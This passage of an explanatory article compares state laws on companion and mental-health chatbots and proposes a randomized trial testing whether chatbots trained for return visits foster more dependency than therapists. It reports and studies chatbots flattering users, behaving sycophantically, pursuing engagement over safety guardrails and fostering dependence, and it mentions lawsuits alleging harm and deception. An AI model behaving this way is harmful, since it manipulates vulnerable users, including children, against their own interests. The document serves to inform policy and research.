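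A second New York law, signed in October, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and protects only minors. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans chatbots from using flattery or emotional appeals and from encouraging a child to isolate themselves. It also bans them from using personal details that a child shared in an earlier session. That may make chatbots less sycophantic, since models agreed more with users when they had those users' profiles, but it would also prevent the continuity that a child would get from a therapist.

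The table sets out what each law requires on advertising, breaks and engagement.

| Law | Who it protects | Advertising | Breaks | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Anyone offered therapy | No advertising of AI as therapy | No rule | No rule |
| Utah | Users of mental health chatbots | No ads targeted using what users type | No rule | No rule |
| California, first law | Known minors (break reminders) | No rule | A reminder every three hours | No rule |
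| California, Adam's Law (June version) | Children | No product ads during chats, and none targeted using a child's data | Default time limits; no discouraging breaks | No excessive sycophancy |
| New York, first law | All users of companion chatbots | No rule | "Not a human" notice every three hours | No rule |
| New York, second law | Minors | No rule | No rule | No flattery; no pursuit of engagement that overrides safety guardrails |

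The last rule in the table still lets a company train a chatbot for engagement as long as its safety rules take priority. Several of the law's other categories are vague. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear where ordinary conversation ends and banned behaviour begins.

Rules on rewards are more common in other states. Most of the 12 laws reviewed in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) have extra protections for minors, which generally include measures against points or rewards that maximise engagement. Nine of the 12 laws do not take effect until 2027, so nobody yet knows how well they work. An app like Flourish, which gives users streaks and badges, might have to remove them for teenagers but could keep them for adults.

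Moen notes that no federal statute covers these products. In December 2025 the president issued an executive order directing the Department of Justice to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatening to withhold federal funding from states with onerous rules. The order doesn't override state laws as an act of Congress could, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, but it makes their future uncertain. States can also use older laws. Levy reports that in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

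None of the four states' laws requires a company to tell an adult when they no longer need its chatbot. Therapists have a duty to tell clients when they no longer need therapy, even if enforcement is weak. But an auditor can test a chatbot's replies to a thousand goodbyes in an afternoon, which no licensing authority can do with a therapist.

### A trial that could test the claim

A fair test would randomly assign similar patients to a human or an AI, and vary the incentive within each. Researchers could recruit adults with mild to moderate depression or anxiety who want treatment and have no therapist, and divide them among four groups:

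- therapists who earn a fee for each session
- therapists on a salary
- a chatbot trained to make users return
- the same chatbot, trained instead on whether users recover

The fee-paid therapists would need empty slots, because otherwise they would have little financial incentive to keep clients dependent, which is the incentive being tested. Treatment should be free for patients in every group so that only the helper's incentive varies. The researchers could add a smaller group of patients who pay, as private clients do.

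Patients could stop whenever they liked, and therapists and chatbots could propose an ending at any time within a year. Each month a clinician who did not know the patient's group would judge whether they still needed treatment. This gives a direct measure of overtreatment:

unneeded treatment = time treatment ended − time the clinician judged it no longer necessary

Everyone would also complete the same dependency scale every month. The researchers could use the Dutch questionnaire if they replaced "my therapist" with "the person or program that helps me" and checked that all four groups understood the statements the same way. They would also have to agree on a cutoff score for dependency, because the questionnaire doesn't have one.

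The most important measurements would come one, six and twelve months after treatment ended, when patients no longer had access to their therapist or chatbot. Someone who had relied heavily on either but managed well alone afterwards would not count as dependent. The researchers would also need to ask whether patients had turned to another chatbot, since general assistants are easy to get.

Patients' expectations could distort the results. In Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), participants in online therapy for social anxiety expected more from a human, though their anxiety fell almost as much with feedback from an AI. One solution is to hide whether the therapist is human. In Huang, Wu and Yang's trial, described in *Review Reports*, young adults with anxiety received online therapy from either an AI or a human, but those with a human believed they had an AI. This deception would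 be hard to keep up for a year. It would also remove something a trial of dependence ought to measure, since people may depend on a therapist partly because the therapist is a person.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose 10 percent of patients become dependent in one group and 15 percent in another. The usual formula for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference is:

people per group = 7.84 × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85] / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

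Clients of the same therapist tend to have similar results, so the two human-therapist groups would need more people. With 20 clients per therapist and a modest correlation of 0.05 between their results, the number nearly doubles to about 1,330 per group. The whole trial would need about 4,000 patients and more than 130 therapists.

An ethics committee might refuse to let researchers train a chatbot to bring depressed people back as often as possible. The researchers could use a milder version, such as training on users' ratings, and stop the trial if patients got worse. They would also have to keep both chatbots unchanged throughout the trial, and by the end companies would be selling newer ones. The results would therefore be more informative about the two training objectives than about any product on the market. Even a trial of 4,000 patients would be too small to compare rare abuses such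 as sexual exploitation.

The table shows four possible results, with invented rates of dependency six months after treatment.

| What the result would support | Fee-paid therapists | Salaried therapists | Chatbot trained for recovery | Chatbot trained for return visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defenders of AI | 15% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The critics of AI | 10% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Incentives matter on both sides | 15% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
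| Easy access matters more than incentives | 10% | 10% | 15% | 15% |

In the first case, fees make therapists' clients more dependent, while a chatbot is safer than a fee-paid therapist even when its maker wants people to return. In the second, therapists resist the temptation to keep clients dependent, and the company's training objective causes the harm. The third would support the incentive argument for a free academic tool but not for a chatbot trained to bring people back. The fourth would fit Lipson's view that people need time between sessions. In that case, researchers could repeat the trial with a chatbot available for one hour a week.
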